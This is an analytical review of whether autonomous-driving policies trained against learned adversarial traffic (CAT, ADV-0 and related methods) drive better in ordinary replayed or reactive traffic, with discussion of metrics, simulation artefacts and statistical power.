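# Whether driving policies trained against learned adversarial traffic drive better among ordinary human drivers

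## What adversarial co-training is, and why its benefit in ordinary traffic is in doubt

A driving policy is the learned controller of an automated car. It turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path. Engineers often train it in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one. But people rarely crash, so simulated traffic built from recordings of real roads rarely puts the policy in situations where it would fail. Adversarial co-training is one remedy. A second model, the learned adversary, moves other road users to lower the reward of the car being trained (the ego vehicle), usually by causing a collision. Developers regenerate or retrain the adversary as the policy improves.

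Policies trained this way tend to survive attacks better than policies trained without an adversary, as expected given that they practised on attacks. Most drivers on real roads keep their lane, mostly yield when they should, and try to avoid crashes rather than cause them. Training against attackers could help or hinder a policy among such drivers, and there are decent reasons to expect either.

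### The driving task as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In *CAT*, their paper on the widely used method of closed-loop adversarial training, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe driving as a reinforcement learning problem with four components.

The state, s, is the information the policy has at a given moment. In their set-up, this is the car's own steering, heading and speed, the distance and direction of the next two checkpoints on its route, and the readings of 72 simulated laser beams that reach 50 metres in every direction. The action, a, is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The transition function, f, determines the next state from the current state and action. Because the state includes the car's surroundings,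 f includes the behaviour of everybody else on the road. The reward is R = d − ηc, where d is the distance gained toward the destination, c is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and η sets how much a collision weighs against progress.

The expected return J(π, f) of a driving policy π is the average total reward it collects over an episode of T steps in traffic that behaves according to f. Ordinary training holds f fixed and optimizes π to maximize J.

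How bold or cautious a policy becomes depends partly on reward weights chosen before any adversary is introduced. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator that most later work on this question also uses. By default, it rewards distance covered and deducts 1 point for hitting another vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. The collision penalty alone equals the reward for about a metre of progress. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode, so a car that crashes with 60 metres to go also loses the reward for those 60 metres.

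### Two players and one reward

Adversarial co-training replaces the fixed f with an opponent's choice. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f \in F}\ J(\pi, f)$$

F is the set of traffic behaviours open to the adversary. For a given policy π, the inner minimum is the lowest reward the policy gets in any traffic from F. The outer maximum is taken over policies, so the solution is the policy with the best worst case. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

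*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme for simulated robots that walk, hop and swim, with an adversary that pushed on their bodies. Driving versions soon followed. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) let an adversary disturb the steering and acceleration of a lone car. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) trained adversarial cars against a rule-based driver that never changed.

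Strictly speaking, Wachi's work is a search for failures, since only one side learns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the zero-sum formulation.

Nobody solves the game exactly. Pinto and colleagues instead hold the adversary fixed while they improve the policy for some number of updates, then hold the policy fixed while they improve the adversary, and repeat. They improve the adversary too because a policy facing one unchanging opponent can memorise how to beat it. In the driving version by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary's turn consists of choosing a path for one other car before an episode starts. The program uses the ego vehicle's latest recorded runs through that scene to pick a path likely to collide with the ego vehicle.

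The set F has to exclude some physically possible movements. If it contained all of them, the adversary could ram the ego vehicle at will, every policy would score about equally badly, and the policy would learn nothing from training. Pinto and colleagues point out that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the policy from completing its task. Wachi adds that a group of cars trying to hit the driver under test will succeed, and that such failures don't help anyone improve the driver. Zhang and colleagues require F to match the distribution of realistic traffic, since otherwise the policy learns to handle situations it will never face.

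Researchers enforce this limit in different ways. Pinto and colleagues cap the force of the pushes. Ma and colleagues cap the disturbance at 20% of the car's maximum acceleration and steering. Wachi gives each adversarial car a personal reward for reaching its own goal safely, which it loses if it rams somebody. The most common method today is a traffic prior, a model fitted to recordings of how human road users normally move. Zhang and colleagues draw 32 candidate paths from such a model and choose one as the attack by weighing how likely each path is against how likely it is to cause a collision.

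A team from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Tongji University and McGill University puts the same idea in one formula in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a method called ADV-0. If Y is a path for the adversarial car, their ideal adversary picks it with probability

$$P_{adv}(Y) \propto P_{prior}(Y)\, e^{-J(\pi, Y)/\tau}$$

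The first factor is the path's probability under the traffic prior, and the second grows as the policy's return against that path falls. The temperature τ controls how strongly the second factor counts. With a very high τ, traffic stays close to ordinary, while a τ close to zero leaves only the worst case for the policy.

### Test settings and measures

Researchers use two kinds of simulation to represent ordinary traffic. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle, so the car behind will not brake if the ego vehicle slows down. In reactive traffic, they do respond, most often by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The recordings mostly come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a large collection of road-user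 trajectories. A policy's nominal performance is how well it drives in such traffic with no adversary present.

Four measures recur in these studies. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers. The crash rate is the share of episodes in which it hits another road user, and the off-road rate is the share in which it leaves the road. The success rate is the share in which it reaches its goal without doing either.

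None of the four measures is reliable on its own. A policy can have a low crash rate because it swerves onto the verge whenever a car comes close, or because it hardly moves. Suppose policy A covers 60% of its routes on average and crashes in 15% of episodes, while policy B covers 75% and crashes in 18%. A looks safer, but it has 25 crashes for every hundred full routes' worth of driving, and B has 24. Route completion is also ambiguous, because it falls both when a car drives too slowly and when a crash cuts the episode short.

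### Why robustness might cost progress

A merge illustrates the argument for a trade-off. Another driver is approaching in the lane the ego vehicle needs to enter. Merging earns +10 if the other driver yields and −100 if he blocks, while waiting earns +4 either way.

A policy that maximises its worst-case reward always waits, because merging could earn −100 and waiting earns 4. For a policy that maximises its average reward, the best choice depends on p, the share of drivers who block. Merging earns an average of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which beats 4 whenever p is below 6/110, about 5.5%. If one driver in a hundred blocks, merging earns 8.9 on average, so the worst-case policy gives up an average of 4.9 at every merge, more than half of the 8.9 it could have earned. Waiting also delays the drivers behind and may confuse a driver who slowed down to let the car in, since merging depends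 on shared expectations about who goes first.

The 5.5% threshold depends on the penalty for a blocked merge. It drops to about 0.6% with a penalty of 1,000 and rises to 30% with a penalty of 10. A designer who sets a high penalty out of fear of collisions has already made the policy timid, and training it against an adversary makes it more so.

Limiting F can change whether the policy merges. Suppose the adversary may raise the share of blockers to at most q. The worst case is then a share of q, and the policy merges if q is below 5.5%. If q is 10%, merging has a worst-case expected payoff of −1, so the policy waits, even if the true share on the road is 1%.

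The ADV-0 formula behaves in much the same way. If 1% of drivers block under the prior and the policy always merges, the formula raises the share of blockers to 2.9% at τ = 100, and merging remains the better choice. At τ = 50 it raises the share to 8.4%, and waiting becomes better. But a policy that waits earns +4 whatever the other driver does, so the adversary can no longer lower its score by blocking. The share of blockers falls back to 1%, and merging becomes the better choice again. Training that alternates between the policy and the adversary can cycle like this for a long time. In the ADV-0 experiments, an intermediate temperature gave the best results. Performance suffered at temperatures close to zero, probably because the attacks were too strong for the policy early in training, and at high temperatures the attacks were little more than random variation.

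Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback in an early study. Their car kept or changed lanes on an empty, straight three-lane road while an adversary interfered with its controls. In the strictly zero-sum version, the adversary had little reason to choose less than the maximum disturbance. Some driving policies became too conservative, some never recovered from failing early in training, and some adapted to the constant maximum disturbance and performed badly under any other kind. Most of the robust methods did worse than plain reinforcement learning on both efficiency and safety. The one that did well rewarded the adversary for using smaller disturbances and trained each side against an average of its opponent's past behaviour. It improved safety with a small loss of reward.

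I would not rely heavily on this experiment, because it has no traffic in it. Performance also got worse on both counts, which is not really a trade-off, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the training had settled on poor solutions.

### Why the same training might help everywhere

The merging example assumes that the policy has a good estimate of p and that it cannot tell a blocker from a driver who will yield. If the policy can tell them apart, for example because a blocker speeds up, it can merge in front of yielders and wait for blockers. It then earns an average of 10(1 − p) + 4p, which is 9.94 when one driver in a hundred is a blocker, compared with 8.9 for always merging and 4 for always waiting.

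But a policy has to meet blockers to learn that distinction. If 1% of drivers block and the training data contain 40 merges, there is about a two-in-three chance that none involves a blocker. Ma and colleagues point out more generally that failures can be so rare in natural traffic that even a large penalty for them barely changes the average reward, so training does little to fix them. An adversary supplies the missing cases. On this view, training against it doesn't make the policy drive worse in ordinary traffic, provided that its blockers show the same telltale signs as human ones.

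The same result could come simply from more varied training. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, one hour of traffic in total. With plain log replay, a policy drives through that same hour repeatedly while every other car does exactly what it did before, so it can do well by fitting the quirks of those 400 scenes. An adversary that reroutes one car each time breaks up the repetition, which could improve the policy even if the new routes weren't adversarial.

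Some early evidence suggests that adversarial training can help even when no adversary is present. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and tested them without an adversary. On four of their five simulated robots, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average reward than the standard ones, and on the fifth, an easy balancing task, the two did about equally well. The analogy with driving is loose, because a walking robot that has learned to brace itself may lose little on level ground, whereas a car prepared for a cut-in may drive worse at every junction. In driving, ADV-0 reports that the gap between performance on training scenes and on unseen ones narrows when the adversary keeps adapting, as one would expect if the policy had been overfitting.

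The same team also offers a theoretical argument for transfer, a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

$$J(\pi, P_{real}) \ \geq\ J(\pi, P_{adv}) - \frac{\gamma V_{max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{E[D_{KL}]}$$

Here P_real and P_adv are real and adversarial traffic, γ is the discount factor (the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay), V_max is the largest possible return, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's distribution of paths is from the traffic prior. The proof expresses the difference in return between the two kinds of traffic as a sum of differences at each step in the value of the next state. It then bounds each of those differences by the distance between the two distributions of paths. So a policy that does well against the adversary should do nearly as well in real traffic, as long as the adversary's distribution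 stays close to the prior.

The bound is less reassuring once actual values are put in. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, which makes the factor in front of the square root about 140 times V_max. Since returns lie between −V_max and +V_max, the bound is informative only if the divergence is below roughly 0.0002. In the ADV-0 team's long training runs, the adversary's reported drift was 0.27.

The proof also assumes that the traffic prior closely matches real traffic, which the team acknowledges is a strong assumption. And a lower bound on one policy's return doesn't show that it does better than another policy. In the merging example, the policy that always waits has an excellent lower bound, +4 in any traffic, but it is still the wrong policy for a road where 1% of drivers block.

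### What would tell the two apart

The trade-off hypothesis predicts that in ordinary traffic an adversarially trained policy covers less of its route, waits more or brakes harder than a policy trained without an adversary, and that these effects grow as the attacks get stronger or less plausible. The transfer hypothesis predicts fewer crashes on unseen ordinary scenes with equal or better route completion. Fewer crashes with less progress would do little to decide between the two hypotheses, as policies A and B illustrate.

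The amount of training data may matter most to whether adversarial training helps. If adversaries help mainly by adding variety, the benefit should shrink as the number of recorded scenes grows from hundreds to many thousands, and simpler variation, such as random changes to the other cars' paths, should provide much of the same benefit. If adversaries instead teach the policy something that ordinary traffic rarely contains, the benefit should persist as the data grows. More recordings would not remove the delay in the merging example, because a policy that plans for 10% blockers keeps waiting however much traffic it has seen.

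Both hypotheses could therefore be right at different scales, with adversaries helping a policy trained on an hour of recordings and hindering one trained on a thousand hours. A fair test needs a strong baseline trained on plenty of ordinary traffic, a control with non-adversarial variety, and other drivers who respond when the ego vehicle hesitates. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a recorded driver who slowed down to let someone in will slow down again whether or not the ego vehicle takes the gap.

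## How ordinary traffic is simulated, and what each test can show

Most measurements of performance in ordinary traffic in this literature come from log replay of very short recordings. Zhang and colleagues held back 100 WOMD scenes from training for these tests. Like the training scenes, each lasts nine seconds and contains a map of the road and the position and heading of every road user, sampled ten times a second.

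MetaDrive builds the road from the map, starts the ego vehicle where the car that made the recording started, and sets that car's final position as the destination. Every tenth of a second, a physics engine moves the ego vehicle as the policy directs, and the simulator moves all other road users to their recorded positions for that moment. The episode ends when the ego vehicle arrives, hits something or leaves the road, or when the recording runs out.

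A hundred such scenes add up to 15 minutes of driving. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes with complex interactions between vehicles, and every scene includes another road user that WOMD labels as an object of interest to the recording car. A crash rate from this test therefore describes busy moments and cannot be converted into crashes per hour on an average road.

### When the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path

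Replay is accurate only as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the recording car did. Suppose the recording car drove at a steady 12 m/s with another car 12 metres behind it, and the policy under test instead brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds and then holds 6 m/s. The car behind continues at its recorded 12 m/s. It closes 6 metres of the gap while the ego vehicle is braking and the other 6 metres in the next second, then hits it from behind. A human driver would have had three seconds to respond. The crash rate includes collisions regardless of fault, so this one counts against the policy.

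A replayed car can hit the policy's car from behind even if the policy doesn't brake hard. A policy that averages 2 m/s less than the recording car is 18 metres behind it after nine seconds. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind the recording car at 10 m/s leaves a gap of only 15 metres.

Moving earlier than the recording car did is also risky, because a replayed car will not brake for an ego vehicle that enters its path. Replay therefore favours a policy that keeps to the recording car's timing, which is not quite the same as driving well.

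Replay could mislead in two ways when adversarial training has made a policy timid. The policy slows down earlier than the recording car did, so replayed cars behind it run into it, and the test records a loss of progress as a loss of safety. The test also leaves out the delay and confusion that the policy's hesitation would cause real drivers, because replayed drivers can't be delayed or confused.

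### How often a simple driver crashes in unmodified recordings

One way to gauge the size of the problem is to put a simple, well-understood driver in the ego vehicle and change nothing else. The usual choice is IDM, whose formula for the car's acceleration is

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

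Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. The target gap s* is a minimum distance s₀ plus the distance the car covers in T seconds, plus an extra margin when it is closing in. With s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds, a car following at a constant 10 m/s has a target gap of 17 metres. The formula has no term for cars behind, alongside or crossing.

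Zhang and colleagues ran three ego vehicles through 100 unmodified test scenes. The one that repeated the recording car's path never crashed, which shows that the recordings contain no collisions. The IDM ego crashed in 34% of scenes and a pretrained reinforcement learning policy in 14%.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, has a similar table, with crash rates of 19.03% for an IDM ego and 16.80% for a reinforcement learning policy. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the ADV-0 team counted only collisions with the one vehicle designated as the adversary, and any other crashes would add to its totals. Its percentages match whole numbers of crashes out of 494 (94 for the IDM ego and 83 for the learned policy), which suggests that the team ran this test on nearly all of its 500 scenes.

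The 34% is probably not the share of scenes that replay spoils, because some of those crashes probably happen when followers cannot brake, and others because IDM does not account for crossing and merging traffic. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two. A careful human could settle the question by driving the ego vehicle through the same replayed scenes. The rate of crashes that the driver did not cause would be the lowest crash rate that could reasonably be expected of any policy. Without that figure, a policy that lowers its crash rate from 20% to 13% may be driving better, or it may be tracking the recording car more closely.

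### Traffic that reacts

Simulators can avoid the problem of a replayed follower that cannot brake by using vehicles that react to the car being tested. The planning benchmark nuPlan scores planners both with replayed road users and with vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Waymax, Waymo's simulator for scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, also lets users choose between replayed and IDM-controlled vehicles. A good score in the reactive mode shows that a planner drives well among IDM vehicles, which differ from human drivers in measurable ways.

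Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues tested some of these traffic models in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*. They cut 16 hours of drone recordings from motorway entries and exits in Germany into ten-second snippets and let one model at a time control all the cars in a snippet, about 26 on average. Only 0.8% of their IDM cars, which also had a rule for changing lanes, hit another car in a snippet, and none left the road. But after five seconds, an IDM car was on average 5.31 metres from its recorded path, compared with 0.93 metres for the best learned model.

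The distributions of speed and acceleration differed even more. Bitzer and colleagues compared them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. IDM scored 0.040 for speed and 0.176 for acceleration, while the best learned model scored 0.0008 and 0.0086. A policy trained or tested among IDM cars therefore encounters traffic that speeds up and slows down quite differently from human drivers.

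Learned traffic models have problems too. The simplest ones, which copy the recorded driver's next move one step at a time, had collision rates of 2.7% to 3.1% and spent 4% to 7% of the time off the road. When Bitzer and colleagues added a collision penalty to their best model, its collision rate fell from 0.39% to 0.17%, but its time off the road rose from 0.59% to 2.28%, and its acceleration score rose from 0.0086 to 0.0235, further from human driving. This is the kind of trade-off in question here, although no adversary was involved.

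Learned models are also trained mostly on recordings of people responding to other people. If an ego vehicle stops for no visible reason on a slip road, the recordings contain few examples of what the driver behind does next, so the model's prediction is largely a guess. A model can match the average speed and spacing of human traffic very well and still respond badly to an ego vehicle that drives unusually.

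Bitzer and colleagues also compared models trained to control every car with models trained to control one car among replayed ones, testing both in scenes where the model controlled every car. The models trained among replayed cars had more collisions in seven of nine configurations, the same number in one and fewer in one. Both kinds of model learned by imitation and only on motorways, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning at city junctions. It is still a reason to doubt that skill learned among replayed cars transfers fully to traffic that responds.

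#### The same policies in both kinds of traffic

ADV-0 tested four groups of policies on the same recorded scenes in both modes. Three groups had trained against different adversaries and one on plain replay. In one mode the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other they followed IDM plus a lane-changing rule. For the scenes, ADV-0 mined 500 further segments from WOMD and selected those with very small safety margins, harsh braking or unusual movements. This selection comes to about 96 scenes if the paper's percentages refer to those 500 segments.

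The share of episodes with a near miss rose for all four groups in reactive traffic, by between 2.5 and 7.7 percentage points. The groups ranked in the same order as before on both near misses and average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed and course. The average smallest time to collision fell by 35% to 46% when the traffic became reactive. The two best groups also swapped places, although the gap between them was smaller than the spread between training runs. Switching to reactive traffic changed this score by more than the three adversarially trained groups differed from one another.

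Nearly all of that fall came from one category, scenes in which two vehicles pass through the same spot within a second of each other. The ADV-0 policies' average there dropped from 2.55 seconds to 0.49, while in the other three categories no group's average moved by more than about a tenth of a second. A likely reason is that IDM cars respond only to whatever is ahead in their lane, not to a car crossing in front of them. If so, the "reactive" traffic is least responsive at crossings, which is where human drivers negotiate most.

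The comparison also leaves out crash rate and route completion by mode, though it reports near misses, time to collision and jerk. The team counts an episode as a near miss only if no collision follows, so a policy could improve its near-miss rate by crashing instead. The stable order is mildly encouraging for those who rely on replay, but it comes from scenes the team selected for danger, so it provides little evidence about merges and junctions where nothing unusual happened.

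### How much a hundred scenes can show

If a policy crashes in a share p of scenes, the share observed in a sample of n scenes has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured rate of 20% over 100 trials has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

The comparison of two policies is less certain still. If one crashes in 20% of scenes and the other in 13%, and the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

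$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{100}} \approx 0.052$$

The 7-point gap is then about 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good policies would show a gap that large roughly 18% of the time. A study would need about 440 scenes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 20% to 13%, and about 6,000 per policy for a drop from 20% to 18%.

The two IDM figures, 34% of 100 scenes and 19.03% of (apparently) 494, differ by 15 points. By the same arithmetic, that gap has a standard error of 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The different counting rules, or different settings of the IDM driver, are more likely explanations.

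#### Pairing

Treating the results as independent is too pessimistic when both policies drive through the same scenes, as they usually do. Some scenes are hard for everybody, and a paired analysis removes that shared difficulty by looking only at scenes where the two policies had different outcomes. How much this helps depends on how many crashes they have in common:

| Scenes where both crash | Only the first crashes | Only the second crashes | Standard error of the 7-point gap |
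|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 12 | 5 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 5.1 points |

In the top row, the second policy fixes seven scenes and breaks none, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time. In the bottom row, the overlap is about what two unrelated policies would produce, and pairing gains nothing. All three rows have the same overall rates of 20% and 13%. Zhang and colleagues report the rates but not the scene-by-scene outcomes, so a reader cannot tell which row applies.

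Pairing also compares two particular trained networks. It can show that one crashes less than the other on the tested scenes without showing whether the training method caused the difference.

#### Repeated training runs

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its random start, so two runs of the same method can produce noticeably different drivers. ADV-0 reports five training runs for each of six learning algorithms. For policies trained and tested on plain replay, the average crash rate was 20.9%, and the typical standard deviation between runs was 3 points. Two runs of the same method would therefore commonly differ by about 4 points.

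The figures from Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their pretrained policy crashed in 14% of unmodified scenes, while the policies they trained on plain replay as a baseline for CAT crashed in 19.89%. None of these policies had been trained against an adversary. They may have differed in length of training or other settings, but the gap of 6 percentage points is about as large as the gains reported for adversarial training.

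Averaging over several runs reduces this part of the uncertainty, but not the part that comes from the choice of scenes, because every run uses the same hundred. If that hundred happens to include twice as many awkward left turns as WOMD at large, the average carries the same bias however many runs it includes. A ± figure that reflects the spread between runs can therefore be well below the 4 points of the sampling formula without contradicting it. Zhang and colleagues report ±1.95 beside their baseline's crash rate and do not state how many runs the figure is based on.

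Pairing and repetition do not remove the artefacts of replay. If following cars that cannot brake add 5 points to a timid policy's crash rate, a larger study will estimate that rate more precisely but still include the 5 points.

### Why a weak baseline can hide a trade-off

The recording car finished every one of these scenes without a crash, but the baselines did far worse. Zhang and colleagues' replay-trained policy covered 72.9% of its route on average and crashed in a fifth of scenes. ADV-0 reports 72.7% route completion and a 21.0% crash rate for its baseline, which used the same learning algorithm. Two published planners that learn by imitating human driving did no better in ADV-0's replay test, crashing in 22.0% and 25.5% of scenes before any adversarial fine-tuning.

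A policy like this still makes plain mistakes, so almost any improvement in its training could make it both safer and faster. Safety and progress compete only when a policy has few such mistakes left. If adversarial training lowers a weak policy's crash rate without changing its progress, there may be no trade-off, or the policy may still make too many mistakes for the trade-off to appear.

Route completion can also hide slower driving, because a crash cuts the route short. Suppose crashes happen halfway along the route on average. Reducing the crash rate from 20% to 13% then adds 3.5 points to route completion by itself. If the policy also drives more slowly and loses 3.5 points as a result, the two effects cancel, and the table shows fewer crashes with no change in route completion.

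A stronger baseline can reveal a drawback of adversarial training. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a policy called CARRL to make an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO. Their adversary distorted what the policy observed at a few critical moments, rather than moving other cars. With no attacks, the standard learning algorithm PPO already completed the turn in every episode without a collision, so CARRL had no room to improve on safety. CARRL also succeeded every time, but it averaged 10.98 m/s compared with PPO's 12.97, about 15% slower.

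CARRL's result looks much better against SAC, a weaker baseline and the other standard algorithm, on which CARRL is built. Without attacks, SAC completed only 89% of the turns, at 12.81 m/s. CARRL succeeds more often and collides less, but it drives more slowly. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed justified for the sake of caution, which is reasonable for a single turn, though a junction full of such cars would move less traffic. All the other cars in the experiment follow IDM, and studies run only in synthetic traffic like this cannot show how human drivers would respond.

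### Many papers, few recordings

The papers on this subject provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many take their scenes from the same dataset, WOMD, and nearly all run in MetaDrive. CAT and ADV-0 each use 500 WOMD scenes, with the same split between training and testing. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called AlignADV, uses 480, with 382 for training and 98 for testing. SEAL and Adv-BMT, two other adversarial training methods, also take their scenes from WOMD.

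The studies share more than the recordings. Like Zhang and colleagues, Mei and colleagues train with the TD3 learning algorithm and generate attacks starting from the same motion-prediction model, and they take the settings for both from earlier papers in the series. ADV-0 also models its experiments on the protocols of CAT, SEAL and SAGE, another method that generates adversarial scenes. A shared protocol makes methods easier to compare, but any flaw in it, such as followers that cannot brake, recurs in every paper that adopts it.

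Five independent tests of 100 scenes each would together provide as much evidence as one test of 500 scenes. Five tests on mostly the same 100 scenes reduce the error from the choice of scenes little more than one test does, because an unlucky draw affects them all. Researchers have enough data to avoid this problem. The ADV-0 team mined 500 further segments for its test in two traffic modes, and that many segments, drawn without regard to danger, would be enough to detect a drop in the crash rate from 20% to 13%.

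## Crash rates in replayed Waymo traffic after closed-loop adversarial training: CAT

Much of this shared protocol goes back to the CAT experiment, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. Several newer methods report better results, but most of them build on CAT or are compared with it. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) uses CAT's training schedule and its model of how other cars move. *RCG* (2025), which uses data from real crashes, keeps CAT's pipeline and replaces only the rule for choosing an attack. Mei and colleagues were still using CAT as their baseline in June 2026.

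Much of CAT's appeal is its speed, since a generator must run in seconds to supply new attacks as the policy improves. STRIVE, the strongest rival generator of dangerous scenes that Zhang and colleagues tested, took 153 seconds per scene on average, while CAT took 3.3 seconds in its full form and 0.7 seconds in a reduced one. Over ten thousand training episodes, that is nearly 18 days of computing for STRIVE and about nine hours for the full form of CAT.

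### How CAT chooses an attack

A CAT scene contains the ego vehicle, one opponent and any number of other vehicles. The opponent is the car labelled in WOMD as interacting with the recording car. The other vehicles follow their recorded movements, apart from changes that stop them from hitting one another. Zhang and colleagues justify using a single opponent by arguing that most accidents involve two road users.

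CAT keeps the first second of each scene as recorded and feeds it, with the map, to DenseTNT, a model trained on recordings to predict where cars will go next. DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the opponent over the remaining eight seconds and gives each a probability, and CAT then picks one.

Let X be the map and the first second of traffic, Y_op a path for the opponent and Y_ego a path for the ego vehicle. CAT looks for the opponent path that is most probable given that a crash happens. Bayes' rule splits that probability into three factors:

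$$P(Y_{ego}, Y_{op} \mid \text{crash}, X)\ \propto\ P(Y_{op} \mid X)\; P(Y_{ego} \mid Y_{op}, X)\; P(\text{crash} \mid Y_{ego}, Y_{op})$$

DenseTNT supplies the first factor, the traffic prior. The second is the probability that the ego vehicle takes a certain path when the opponent takes Y_op. The third is the probability that the two paths end in a collision. Multiplying the three factors and summing over the ego vehicle's possible paths gives a score for each opponent path.

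CAT estimates the second factor from the ego vehicle's five latest runs through the scene, which it stores, because a half-trained policy does not drive like a human and a model of human driving would predict it poorly. It weights each run by the probability of the actions the policy took. This weight is a product over every step, so small differences compound. If each action in one run were 5% more probable than the matching action in another, the first run would have about 50 times the weight after 80 steps.

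For the third factor, CAT compares the outlines of the two cars at every tenth of a second. If they first overlap at step k, the factor is 0.99^k, and if they never overlap it is zero. The discount reflects the falling reliability of the predicted path. A collision one second into the prediction counts for 0.90, and one at eight seconds for 0.45. The score of opponent path i is then

$$\text{score}_i = P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\, c_{ij}$$

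where P_i is DenseTNT's probability for the path, Q_j the weight of the ego vehicle's run j, and c_ij the collision factor. The opponent drives the path with the highest score. If no path hits any of the recorded runs, CAT picks the one that comes closest, as Stoler and colleagues describe it.

#### One scene, step by step

On their project page, Zhang and colleagues show a junction where the opponent drove straight on in the recording and turns left in CAT's version. Suppose the ego vehicle is coming the other way, its five recorded runs have equal weight, and three of the 32 paths look like this (the numbers are invented):

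| Opponent's path | Probability | Recorded runs it hits | Time of impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.70 | 0 of 5 | none | 0 |
| Left turn at normal speed | 0.08 | 3 of 5 | 4 seconds | 0.032 |
| Fast left turn | 0.02 | 5 of 5 | 3 seconds | 0.015 |

CAT chooses the left turn at normal speed, although the fast turn hits more of the stored runs. The simulator resets the scene, and the opponent makes the turn while the policy drives. Suppose the policy brakes in time. The new run replaces the oldest one in the store, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. If the normal turn would have hit the replaced run, it now hits only two of the five, and its score falls to 0.021. After another successful run, the score falls to 0.011, and CAT switches to the fast turn if that turn still hits all five.

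So the attacks become less probable as the policy improves, and the formula sets no limit on how improbable they can get. The path straight ahead scores zero, so it would not be chosen even if DenseTNT gave it a probability of 0.99. The traffic prior ranks the attacks against one another, but it does not keep the opponent from attacking more often than real drivers cause trouble.

#### What the adversary leaves out

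The second factor in the formula is supposed to depend on what the opponent does, but the stored runs don't, because the policy drove them before CAT chose the opponent's new path. The opponent therefore aims at where the ego vehicle went earlier and follows the new path to the end whatever the ego vehicle does this time. *RCG* also notes that CAT can't adapt during a run.

Storing several runs partly makes up for this. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on the same three drivers that they had run through unmodified scenes. CAT caused the driver that repeated the recording car's path to crash in 91% of scenes with either one stored run or five. Using five stored runs instead of one raised the crash rate from 71% to 86% for IDM and from 62% to 69% for the pretrained policy.

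CAT also scores only collisions. Zhang and colleagues prove that causing a crash is equivalent to minimising the ego vehicle's reward, but their proof assumes that a policy always keeps driving toward its destination and collects the full reward for distance unless it crashes. Under that assumption, an opponent that delays the ego vehicle without hitting it does not lower its reward, although such a driver can slow a policy considerably on a real road. In *ADV-0*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for using proxy objectives of this kind, which they say make the adversary's objective differ from the policy's.

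Some of the attacks may also make a crash unavoidable. When Mei and colleagues let a rule-based expert drive against DenseTNT's paths, they counted 606 unsolvable cases, or about 4%. That percentage matches a total of 15,360 paths, with 32 candidates for each of their 480 scenes. CAT favors the paths that cause crashes, so the unsolvable share of the attacks it launches is probably higher.

### Four ways of training the same policy

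Zhang and colleagues trained a driving policy from scratch with TD3 on 400 scenes and tested it on 100 others. They repeated this with four kinds of training traffic.

The replay-only policy trained on recorded traffic without attacks. For the rule-based attacks, a program fitted a smooth curve through a mix of points from the ego vehicle's planned route and the opponent's original path. The opponent then drove along this curve, which put it in the ego vehicle's way whether or not a human would drive like that. For the attacks fixed in advance, the team generated paths once, before training, that collided with the recording car's path. CAT generated its attacks during training, against the policy's latest runs.

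CAT's training traffic may not consist entirely of attacks. The algorithm published by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack in every episode, but Stoler and colleagues describe a mixed schedule in which the chance of an attack rises during training. If the reported policies were trained this way, they also practised on a good deal of plain replay, which may have helped them keep their ordinary driving skills.

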